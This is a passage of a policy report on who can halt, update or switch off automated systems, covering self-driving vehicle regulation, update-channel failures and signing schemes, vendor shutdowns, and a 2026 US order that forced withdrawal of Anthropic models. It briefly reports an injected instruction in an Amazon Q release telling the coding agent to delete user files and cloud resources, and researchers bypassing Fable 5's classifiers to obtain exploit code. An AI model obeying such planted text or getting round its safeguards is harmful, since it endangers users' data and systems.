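The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw the self-driving entity's authorisation. A variation might bar the system from motorways but allow it elsewhere. The operator's licence is separate, so the state can also act against one careless operator without stopping others who use the same software. If the software is at fault, the state can suspend the authorisation, which affects every operator using it.

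Passenger services have their own permit scheme. A service that resembles a taxi also needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. This gives British cities a say in whether such a service starts.

The Act became law in May 2024 but leaves much to later regulations. In 2025 the government said it would bring forward the passenger permits to allow pilots from spring 2026, and it planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no company will hold a self-driving authorisation before then, so nobody yet knows how readily a minister would suspend one.

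In practice, either company could halt the vehicles. The developer could disable its software, and the operator could stop sending cars out. Letting either company stop the vehicles is useful when stopping is fairly safe. A similar arrangement would be much less attractive for the water utility, where a vendor that withdrew the agent at a bad moment could leave the staff dosing chlorine by hand.

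### California's permits and emergency orders

No federal safety standard specifically covers driverless systems in the United States, although in July 2026 NHTSA opened a year of public comment on new voluntary guidance. States grant permission to operate. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten jurisdictions and found very different arrangements.

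California has the most elaborate permit system for driverless vehicles. A company that wants to carry passengers needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which reviews the vehicle and its technology, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. A company that loses either permit must stop carrying passengers. Local governments have very little authority.

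In Georgia and North Carolina, a company needs only to meet ordinary requirements such as registration, insurance and compliance with traffic law to operate driverless vehicles. Because these states don't issue permits, they can't stop a company by suspending one. Washington, DC, by contrast, has kept the power to order vehicles off the road for unique events.

California's DMV can suspend or revoke a company's permit if it considers the vehicles unsafe. For years it had few formal options between doing nothing and shutting down the service. In August 2023, after a driverless taxi from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet while it investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. In 2025 the DMV drafted rules that would add intermediate steps, including limits on fleet size, area,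 speed and weather.

A separate state law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area, with requirements that apply from July 2026. An official can send the manufacturer an electronic message marking out the area, for example around a burning building. Within two minutes, the manufacturer must pass the order on to its cars. The deadline is for giving the instruction, so a car boxed in by fire engines may take longer to get out.

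The law also requires a telephone line for emergency responders and a way for them to speak to the company's staff through the car. When a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, because there is no driver to ticket. Officials can give orders that the company must obey, but the company keeps direct control of the cars.

### The Cruise case

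On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, as its designers intended after that kind of collision. The taxi dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

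The second part of the accident happened because the car was trying to reach a safer position. It lasted a few seconds, too short for remote staff to step in. The UN rules now address this situation. The draft required a car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent".

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that in many parts of the United States such a person may take a long time to arrive. A car stopped across a dark highway could well cause another crash. But a system shouldn't move the car if it hasn't detected where an injured person is, and the Cruise crash supports the UN's default.

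Cruise's taxis kept running for three weeks until 24 October, when the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and service with immediate effect. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had at first shown it only video that ended with the car's first stop, but Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to review its conduct, reported that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

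The DMV's suspension applied only in California, where Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver at the wheel. The company also ran driverless cars in other states. On 26 October it halted its driverless operations everywhere, which no single state regulator could have ordered.

In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. The company said that with the new version, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. After the recall, Cruise still needed the state's permission to resume service in California. It never resumed its driverless taxi service there, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

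The DMV had ample authority throughout, but on 3 October it lacked an accurate account of the crash and depended on Cruise for one. Reporting duties like those in the UN rules should help, because they specify what the manufacturer must disclose and require the car to record safety data. Regulators would still depend on the manufacturer, however, because it collects the recordings and writes the report.

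### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road and held up traffic.

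Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets. He had to ask because the city had no authority to order them off.

California's emergency area orders did not yet exist, but they might have kept more cars out of the blacked-out districts. They would have done less for the cars already stuck there, some of which needed an answer from the same overloaded staff before they could move. A remote stop or evacuation can fail because too many vehicles need attention at once, even when the network works and everyone agrees on what should happen. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British paper on remote support suggests that regulators may need rules for how a system behaves when the help it expects doesn't come. The blackout is a good reason to have such rules.

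Waymo's decision also shows that commanding a fleet is different from stopping its cars. Many of the cars causing trouble had already stopped, and the company had to keep some cars driving long enough to clear the road.

### What each power reaches

| Power | Who decides | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit suspension | State regulator | Ends the company's right to run driverless cars in that state | The company still has to bring the cars in |
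| Fleet command | The company | Stops or recalls many cars at once | Needs a working connection and, for some cars, human help |
| Emergency area order | Emergency official, in California | Makes the company send its cars away from a marked area | Leaves the rest of the fleet running |
| Police order | Officer at the scene | Stops or moves one car | The software or remote staff must understand it |
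| Stop button | Passenger | Ends one trip at the next suitable place | The car stays in service |

The powers also differ in what they can prevent. An officer may be the first to see that a car is about to drive over a fire hose, but cannot know that 900 other cars have the same fault. The company may know about the fault but not see the hose. A regulator usually learns about both later, but is the only party in the table that can keep a company off the road against its will.

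Waymo passengers can use the app or a screen in the car to ask it to pull over. The car may keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop. This delay is sensible on a bridge but could be dangerous if the passenger asked to stop because the car was heading into floodwater. Passengers have no stronger command that would take the software out of service.

Few of these powers come with a rule about who may restart the vehicle. The company can send a car to its next customer within minutes of a passenger ending a trip, but after a permit suspension it may have to wait for the regulator to agree that the fault is fixed. Shutdown authority is much weaker if the party that caused the problem can decide alone that it has been fixed.

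### When the maker also runs the fleet

Waymo develops its driving system and runs the service, as Cruise did. This makes stopping faster because the company doesn't have to negotiate with a separate operator in each state. Cruise could halt cars in several states, then write the repair, install it and decide which cars should get it first. There is also no dispute over who may restore an earlier version, as there would be between the water utility and its model vendor.

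A combined company can also make repairs before anyone outside knows of them. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles whose older software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. It had finished installing the new software across the fleet in December 2024. The early repair made passengers safer, but the public record of the defect came about five months later, with the recall.

The greater loss is that no second party has its own information about the vehicles. A separate operator would have its own staff and incident logs, and its own licence to protect. If a bus company had owned the Cruise taxi, it would probably have examined the recording on the night of the crash, and it would have had good reason to tell the regulator what it saw. It could also have taken the cars off the road without waiting for the developer to admit a fault.

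Separation also has drawbacks. In an October 2026 paper, Britain's transport officials and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered a similar split between suppliers and carmakers, in which an authority could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the paper lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments among the benefits. Among the risks are that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A developer and an operator could each wait for the other to order a halt, particularly if whoever orders it has to pay for the lost business.

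The British Act lets one company be both the self-driving entity and the licensed operator. The company would then have two sets of duties, and the state could suspend either permission. But two licences don't provide two independent judgments when the same managers answer for both. That makes it more important for the regulator to have direct access to vehicle data and inspectors who can investigate without the company's help.

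## How do update channels fail, and what protects them?

An update channel that lets a company repair a whole fleet overnight can spread harmful software just as quickly, whether the vendor sends it by mistake or an intruder sends it deliberately. Most of the protections are designed to stop intruders. They do much less against mistakes, because a signature check will pass a faulty update if the vendor signed it.

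### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file describing new signs of an attack, and Windows computers that loaded it began to crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

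Windows crashed because a detection feature introduced in February expected 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024). The tests and the first detection rules that used the feature accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. A rule in the July file required a specific value, and the program crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing input. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

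Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). That small percentage is misleading, because large organisations that provide essential services used Falcon heavily. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 US hospitals and found disruptions at 759 of them. The failed services included fetal monitoring and access to patients' scans. About 58 per cent of the hospital services they timed recovered within six hours, but 8 per cent took more than two days. The researchers measured from outside the hospitals, so they could not tell where staff had worked around the failure.

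Withdrawing the file helped only computers that had not yet loaded it. A computer that keeps crashing can't download a repair, so someone had to repair each crashed machine by hand. Getting about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations back online took until 29 July. A water company with crashed computers at 60 unstaffed pumping stations would have had to send someone to each station.

Customers could choose to run the latest version of CrowdStrike's Falcon program or stay one or two versions behind, and many thought this gave them control over their updates. But the July file bypassed that setting, because CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data, not code, and sent such files to everyone at once. Computers at a hospital running an older version could still crash, because every version since February's had the flaw. Microsoft's certification programme tested each version of Falcon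 with the configuration files available at the time, so it did not cover the new ones CrowdStrike sent afterwards.

An operator that can refuse new code but not new settings has much less update authority than it appears to. This is probably the case's most useful lesson for AI agents, because an agent's standing instructions are only text, and a vendor could easily treat a change to them as configuration too.

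CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers set different schedules for test machines and critical systems or lock a system to one version of the content, according to its *One Year Later* (2025). Falcon can also detect repeated crashes and automatically switch a computer to a safe mode.

### The Jeep update, October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids a software update for the telematics box, which connects the car to the mobile network. Some cars then lost power while moving. One owner wrote that the engine cut out at 70 miles an hour on an interstate, in a post that Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* (2025) reproduced.

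The new software could fail to communicate fully with the hybrid drive's control processor, which might then restart while the car was on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) lists 24,238 cars. By 14 October, NHTSA had more than 200 complaints and the Canadian regulator had seven. The manufacturer knew of no crashes or injuries.

Jeep cancelled the update on Friday evening, but its staff told owners that the company could not remove copies already downloaded to cars, even if the owner had not yet seen the prompt to install. On Saturday evening Jeep sent a second update that restored the previous software. Cars received it only if they were switched on and had good mobile coverage. Some owners had already had their cars towed to dealers who knew nothing about the problem.

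Stopping the rollout took less than a day, and the first repair took about another day. The formal process was slower. The manufacturer's safety office opened its investigation on Tuesday 14 October, the day NHTSA called, and decided on Thursday that the cars had a safety defect. According to the recall report, the permanent remedy was still under development.

Bell (2025) reports in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* that owners had to click a message to install the faulty update, but the repair installed automatically. Asking for consent did little to protect the owners who clicked, because they had no way to judge the software. It did help owners who were slow to respond, because it created an unplanned staged rollout in which their cars kept working and they could read the warnings that others had posted.

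The case also shows how hard it is to classify an update by the part it changes. Because a telematics box seems harmless, a carmaker might well have concluded under Regulation 156 that new software for it did not affect any approved system, in which case no authority would have looked at the software before release.

Returning to the old version was an easy decision. Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, noted that the update had not fixed anything critical, so removing it created no new danger. If it had closed a security hole, Jeep would have had to choose between keeping an update that might stop cars on a motorway and removing it, which could let attackers in.

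### When attackers use the channel

In June 2017, attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. They used it to deliver NotPetya, destructive software that then spread by itself between computers and across borders. Within hours it crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

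The SolarWinds attack was much quieter. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, added hidden code to Orion while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the result and began sending it to customers in March 2020, and as many as 18,000 installed it. The intruders spied on about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, and nobody exposed the operation until that December.

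The intruders got in that spring through the updates themselves, so customers who had neglected to install them escaped. Neglecting updates is still a bad policy, because attackers already know about the holes in old software. But installing every signed update promptly is safe only if the company that signs them is secure.

In July 2025, an outsider inserted text into an official release of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant that Amazon distributes as an add-on for a popular program used by software developers. The text instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the release and said that the text had not worked and no customers' resources had been harmed. The harmful part of the update was largely a paragraph of English, which security tools that look for malicious code may miss. An agent that controls pumps could do physical damage by obeying such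 a paragraph.

### Dividing the power to sign

In the simplest update system, one private key signs everything, and it sits on the server that builds the software. Anyone who breaks into that server can send any file to any customer. The Update Framework (TUF), published in 2010, limits what a thief can do with any one key. Its principles include separation of duties, signatures from several people and keys that stay offline (Cappos and Kuppusamy, 2018, *Deep Dive TUF*). Uptane is the version of TUF for vehicles, and *zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026) calls it the current industry standard.

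Both designs give four signing roles separate keys. The numbers below are examples that Uptane gives for a carmaker's main store of software:

| Role | What its signature confirms | Keys needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys count for every role, and how many must sign | 5 of 8, offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | 3 of 4, offline |
| Snapshot | Which versions of these approvals belong together | 1 of 2, often online |
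| Timestamp | That this is the newest list | 1 of 2, often online |

An offline key is one that the update server cannot reach. It might be on a USB stick in a safe, so someone has to fetch it to sign a release. Online keys let a server sign automatically, which is necessary for statements that expire quickly.

Suppose the water utility's integrator uses this design and an intruder takes over its update server, which holds the timestamp and snapshot keys. With those keys, the intruder can hide a new update by presenting an old list of approved files as the newest, but only until that list expires. Renewing the list or adding a malicious file to it requires three targets keys, which are kept offline. Once the integrator discovers the theft, five of the eight root keyholders sign a new list of valid keys, and the stolen keys stop working.

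Requiring several keys helps most when different people hold them in different places. If each of eight keys had a 5 per cent chance of theft, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least five would be about one in 65,000, compared with one in 20 for a single key. But real thefts are rarely independent, and eight keys on eight laptops in the same office, all maintained by the same administrator, may be little better than one. Uptane similarly notes that adding more automated keys to one of its servers gains nothing, because an attacker who controls the server can use them all.

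The requirement also protects against lost keys, since a company that needs five keys of eight can lose three and still sign. Foundries.io's *Offline Factory TUF Keys* recommends having at least three root keys, requiring two to sign, and keeping copies in safes in different places. A customer that loses its only root key will eventually be unable to send updates.

### Two servers that must agree

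Carmakers need to send different software to different cars automatically, which normally means keeping powerful keys online. Uptane deals with this by dividing the work between two servers, which it calls repositories.

The image repository holds every file that the carmaker has approved. People run it, sign its list of files with keys kept offline, and may change it only every few weeks. The director repository is automated. It receives a report of what a car has installed, looks the car up in a database and signs a list of what the car should install next. Under the Uptane standard, the car's main computer accepts a file only if both repositories have signed for it.

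An intruder who controls only the director can therefore choose among approved files but can't add a new one. The intruder could still install brake software that doesn't work with the software in another part of the car, or try to bring back an old version with a known security hole. Some of a car's smaller computers are also too weak to check both signatures, so they check only the director's, and an attacker with the director's key could make them run anything. Industrial controllers are often old and slow too, and a plant might have to put a more powerful computer in front of them to check the signatures.

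The protection requires ongoing computation. Tangade and colleagues, who propose an alternative to part of Uptane, found that checking the report from a car with 100 computers took about 15 seconds. That time matters to a carmaker with millions of cars, but very little to a vendor with 2,000 waterworks.

Neither repository would have stopped SolarWinds. Uptane's standard explicitly excludes attacks on the process that builds the software, because by the time a poisoned file reaches the signers, it looks like any other release. For these attacks, Uptane points to a complementary design called in-toto, in which each person or machine that handles the software signs a record of what it received and produced. A final check shows whether the finished file came from the approved steps. If an intruder changes the code between two steps, the records won't match, but an intruder who controls a step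 and its key could still forge that step's record.

### Going back to an older version

Uptane lets the maker attach a release counter to each file to keep attackers from reinstalling old software with known security holes. A car rejects any file with a lower counter than the one it already has, even if the signature is valid.

This protection stops the operator from going back to an older version on its own. If the new version is dosing badly and the water utility has last month's software on a disk in the control room, its computer still won't install it. Only the holders of the offline targets keys can change that, by approving the old file again with a higher counter. If the vendor holds those keys, the utility has to wait for the vendor.

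In Uptane's preferred arrangement, the maker raises the counter only when going back would be dangerous, usually because the new version closes a security hole. Operators can switch between versions that share a counter, so a utility could move freely among recent versions but not go back past the last important fix. Raising the counter limits which versions operators may reinstall, so a contract for an AI agent should probably require the vendor to justify doing so.

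### Public release logs

Signatures don't show whether a vendor sent every customer the same software. Uptane's director normally gives different cars different instructions, so an attacker or a dishonest vendor could use a similar system to send one waterworks a version that no other customer receives.

A public release log makes this much harder to hide. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read. The list has its own hash, computed from all its entries, so nobody can remove or change an entry without altering that hash. The plant's computer refuses any file without proof that its hash is in the log. For a log with a million entries, a proof needs only about 20 hashes, because each one halves the part of the list that remains to be checked.

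Web browsers rely on the same idea to expose false website certificates, and some software and phone makers log their releases in this way. A log does not prevent a bad release, and SolarWinds would have recorded its poisoned update as an ordinary version. But investigators could have used the log to establish exactly which file went out and when, and a regulator could watch it without asking the vendor for records. Somebody does have to watch the log, because a secret release that nobody notices there is almost as safe for the attacker as one that was never logged.

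### The operator's signature

Requiring several keys to release an update is a security measure, but it also divides authority when different organisations hold the keys. The integrator can release updates alone if its staff hold all the required keys, but if the water utility holds one of them, it has the technical means to block any update to its plant, whatever the contract says.

By default, Uptane gives only the carmaker control over updates. It also describes two arrangements for fleet managers such as rental companies and armed forces:

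- **The fleet runs the director.** The carmaker approves files, and the fleet decides which of them its vehicles install and when. The fleet has full control within the approved set. If an attacker takes over its director, however, the attacker can order combinations that don't work together.
- **The carmaker and the fleet each run a director.** A vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both agree. An attacker would have to take over both to send a bad combination, but a disagreement between the two companies blocks every update.

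In both cases, the fleet gets this power only if the carmaker makes it possible. Uptane notes that a carmaker can store the settings in tamper-resistant hardware so that nobody else can change them. An operator that wants a required signature therefore has to ask for it before buying.

Foundries.io runs a commercial update service for companies that build connected devices. Under its instructions, production updates need two signatures, one from its own online key and one from the customer's offline key, so neither side can release an update to those devices alone. Test devices need only one signature so that engineers can work quickly. The customer is usually the device maker rather than the organisation that uses the device, but the same mechanism could give a key to a user such as a water utility.

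The root keys matter even more than the release keys, because they determine whose signatures count. If the vendor alone controls them, it can remove the utility's key from the list and release updates without the utility's signature. Foundries.io generates each customer's first root key and keeps it on its own servers until the customer replaces it, which it urges customers to do as soon as possible. For the waterworks, the integrator might hold three root keys and the utility two, with four needed for any change, so that neither could change the rules alone. But if the utility lost both of its keys, nobody could change anything, so the utility might want to leave a spare with a trusted third party.

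A threshold could also divide authority among the vendor, the utility and the regulator. Suppose each holds one key and any two keys are enough to approve a change. The vendor and utility would release routine updates. The vendor and regulator could install an urgent repair even if the utility refused, and the utility and regulator could restore an old version that the vendor no longer wanted to support. If all three had to sign, the regulator would become the bottleneck that type approval is meant to avoid. Uptane leaves the role of public authorities open and raises questions such as whether a driver could still pull over if a government command limited the car.

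An operator's signature might well have stopped CrowdStrike's file, because a hospital that first tried it on one spare computer would have seen the crash. Jeep owners did have to agree to the update, and it made little difference, though a fleet manager with a test car might have noticed the loss of power. SolarWinds' customers would almost certainly have signed, because the poisoned program still did its normal job.

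A utility usually can't inspect a vendor's code, but it can test the update on spare equipment, ask how other plants have fared, and schedule the installation for a quiet day rather than just before a storm. Without staff to do these things, the utility will sign as automatically as the Jeep owners clicked. A required signature also can't cover a hosted model, because the vendor can change it without sending the plant a file.

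### How slowly should an update spread?

Staged rollout protects against faults that testing missed, without requiring anyone to understand the code. However, the sites updated last wait longer for repairs. A simple calculation shows when the protection outweighs the delay.

A vendor serves 2,000 utilities and has an update that closes a security hole. The vendor stages the update, installing it at 1 per cent of the utilities on the first day, bringing the total to 10 per cent on the second and updating the rest on the third. If a fault in the update appears during the first day, it affects 20 utilities instead of 2,000.

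The delay leaves 1,980 sites without the repair on the first day and 1,800 on the second, a total of 3,780 site-days of exposure that an immediate release would avoid.

Let *f* be the chance that the update is faulty and *a* the daily chance that an attacker hits any given unpatched site. On average, staging spares 1,980 × *f* sites from a fault and exposes 3,780 × *a* sites to an attack. If the two harms are equally bad, staging pays when

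3,780 × *a* < 1,980 × *f*, or *a* < 0.52 × *f*.

If one update in 200 is faulty, the break-even point is a daily attack chance of about 0.26 per cent per site, or about five successful attacks a day across 2,000 unpatched sites. That rate would be a national emergency, so the case for staging ordinary repairs looks strong.

The result depends on several assumptions. Every fault must appear at the first 20 sites within a day, and the vendor must notice and stop. The update must close the hole completely. The attack chance has to be small and the same for every site on every day. The sum also counts the cost of delay even when the update turns out to be faulty, which matters little if faults are rare. Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a long way:

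| Case | Staging pays when *a* is below | Attacks a day across 2,000 unpatched sites, if 1 update in 200 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.52 × *f* | 5.2 |
| Half of all faults escape both early stages | 0.26 × *f* | 2.6 |
| An attack does ten times as much harm as a fault | 0.052 × *f* | 0.5 |
| Stages are two hours apart instead of a day | 6.3 × *f* | 63 |

The third case is perhaps the most realistic for waterworks, because a fault may only force staff to take over by hand, while an attacker may be trying to poison people. Even one successful attack every two days would then make staging a bad choice.

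The chance of an attack is also unlikely to stay constant. Once a repair is released to the first 20 sites, anyone who obtains the file can compare it with the old version to look for the hole, and Uptane lists this comparison among attackers' possible goals. Tangade and colleagues write that the "zero-day vulnerability window" is collapsing from an average of 771 days to under an hour. However, an attack somewhere in the world within an hour does not mean that a particular waterworks will be attacked that day.

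Shorter stages are often best. CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to withdraw its file, so a two-hour first stage would have confined the crashes to a small group of computers with almost no delay. But short stages only catch faults that appear quickly. An agent that misjudges the chlorine dose after heavy rain could pass all three stages in dry weather. The first 20 sites should therefore differ in size, equipment and water source, and this variety matters more than the number of sites.

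Some utilities also have to receive each update first. If the vendor chooses them, it may prefer small customers that complain less, and those towns would then bear the risk for everyone else. Letting each utility choose its own place in the order is fairer, but most would sensibly wait, and an early stage with no volunteers would not catch any faults. Vendors could offer lower fees or extra support to utilities that agree to go early.

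Required signatures make this problem worse. If the 2,000 utilities took an average of 30 days to sign, they would accumulate 60,000 site-days of exposure, about 16 times as much as the three-day rollout. A utility that wants the right to refuse an update needs to be able to decide within days, and probably within hours for an urgent security repair.

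## What happens when a vendor or government switches a system off?

Separate signing keys and staged rollouts protect a fleet against intruders and mistakes, but not against a deliberate shutdown by the company that rightfully holds the keys, whether by its own choice or on a government's order. Manufacturers of solar inverters and trains have been accused of disabling their customers' equipment. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw two of its AI models from every customer.

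### Inverters, trains and buses

In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and grids use, so the owners lost their solar power. The screens showed a notice that the device was not allowed in that country. The American company Sol-Ark had the rights to sell Deye's hardware in the United States, and the disabled units had reached their owners through other sellers.

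Nobody disputes that the inverters stopped, but the cause is less clear. Press reports described a shutdown from China. Deye said that an automatic check had detected an unauthorised region and that no person had intervened. Sol-Ark said it had no control over inverters that didn't carry its brand. If Deye's account is right, the motive was probably commercial, but the owners still had no say over a check that Deye had built into their equipment.

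The Polish train maker Newag is accused of programming its trains to lock themselves without any outside command. In 2022, several of its trains would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them for a regional railway. SPS hired three security researchers, who extracted the software from the trains' computers. In December 2023, the researchers reported that the software would disable a train under certain conditions, such as when it had stood for about ten days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. They also found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that released the lock.

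The trains failed to start and the researchers got them running again, but Newag denies that it put any such locks in its software and has suggested that outsiders tampered with the software. Newag sued SPS and the researchers, and Polish prosecutors opened an investigation. A competitor's coordinates in the code are hard to explain as an ordinary fault, but they don't prove who put them there.

Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, checked whether electric buses could be stopped remotely before anyone had done it. In 2025 it tested two buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. The Chinese manufacturer of one bus, Yutong, could access it over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics, and this access included the battery and power controls. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus. The other bus, made by the Dutch company VDL, could not receive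 over-the-air updates.

The test showed what Yutong could do, and Ruter did not accuse the company of doing it. Yutong replied that it obeys the law wherever its vehicles run and uses their data for maintenance and improvement. Ruter could disconnect the bus by removing its SIM card, but this would also block software fixes. It planned instead to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect an update before it reached a bus. This would give Ruter some of the control it would have if updates required the operator's signature, without requiring Yutong to redesign anything.

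### Limits on foreign remote access

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament banned remote control of solar plants, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts by companies from countries it considers a threat, including China. The ban has covered new installations since May 2025, and owners of existing ones had until May 2026 to comply. Owners can keep a Chinese inverter if its manufacturer can no longer control it.

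The threshold leaves out most homes, which may matter because one manufacturer can reach many home inverters at once. Ten thousand 10-kilowatt inverters add up to 100 megawatts, about the output of a large solar farm.

A 2021 Texas law bars contracts that would give companies with specified ties to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia remote access to critical infrastructure, including water treatment and the electric grid. However, it exempts access that the operator specifically allows for warranty and support. Vendors are usually given access to provide support, so the exemption could cover much of the access the law was meant to prevent.

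Both laws rest on the assumption that the danger comes from vendors in hostile countries, but a Lithuanian utility could have complied with Lithuania's law and still lost access to an American AI model in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially dangerous requests.

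Amazon researchers then used prompts to bypass some of those safeguards in Fable 5. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order, effective immediately, to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

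The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. A vendor that could separate its users by country, or by how much harm a sudden stop would do, could have complied with far less disruption.

### The legal basis and the objections

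The government did not publish the order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. Those letters usually concern specific customers, whereas this one covered every foreigner.

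The letter cited a power under a 2018 law to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, doubts that these powers extend this far. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

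Anthropic objected mainly on technical grounds, saying the bypass was narrow and involved routine defensive work. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to use a transparent process set out in law.

The order also had defenders. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who argued that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. Mayer Brown saw some factual basis for the government's concern about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported abilities.

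If Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the technique from attackers, who could have used a weaker model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government disclosed no specific finding that outsiders could compare with it. An emergency stop sometimes has to come before the evidence is complete, but keeping the evidence secret once the system is off is much harder to justify, because affected operators can't judge how long the stop will last or whether to contest it.

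### How access returned

The government restored access in stages:

- **26 June:** The Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.
- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again, 19 days after the order. It said that customers who reached the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services would regain access as quickly as possible.

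Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers therefore went through an update as well as a shutdown, and an operator that had tested Fable 5 on 11 June would have needed to test it again on 1 July before relying on it.

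Perez points out that most legal provisions on stopping AI neglect the stage when evidence determines whether a system may restart. The June order was an improvised example, with no dedicated AI law behind it, although members of Congress have since proposed federal shutdown powers. Around the same time, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request under voluntary agreements, so officials had some influence over releases even without an order.

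### The effect on infrastructure operators

Organisations that run and defend infrastructure were among those that lost access to Mythos 5, and some waited two weeks to get it back. They had been using it to look for security holes, so the documented effect was delayed defensive work. Neither Anthropic nor Mayer Brown describes any interruption to water, power or transport.

This result is reassuring, but it is a weak test because the models had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for a careful utility to put one in charge of anything. The same order would probably have done more damage if operators had relied on the models for two years.

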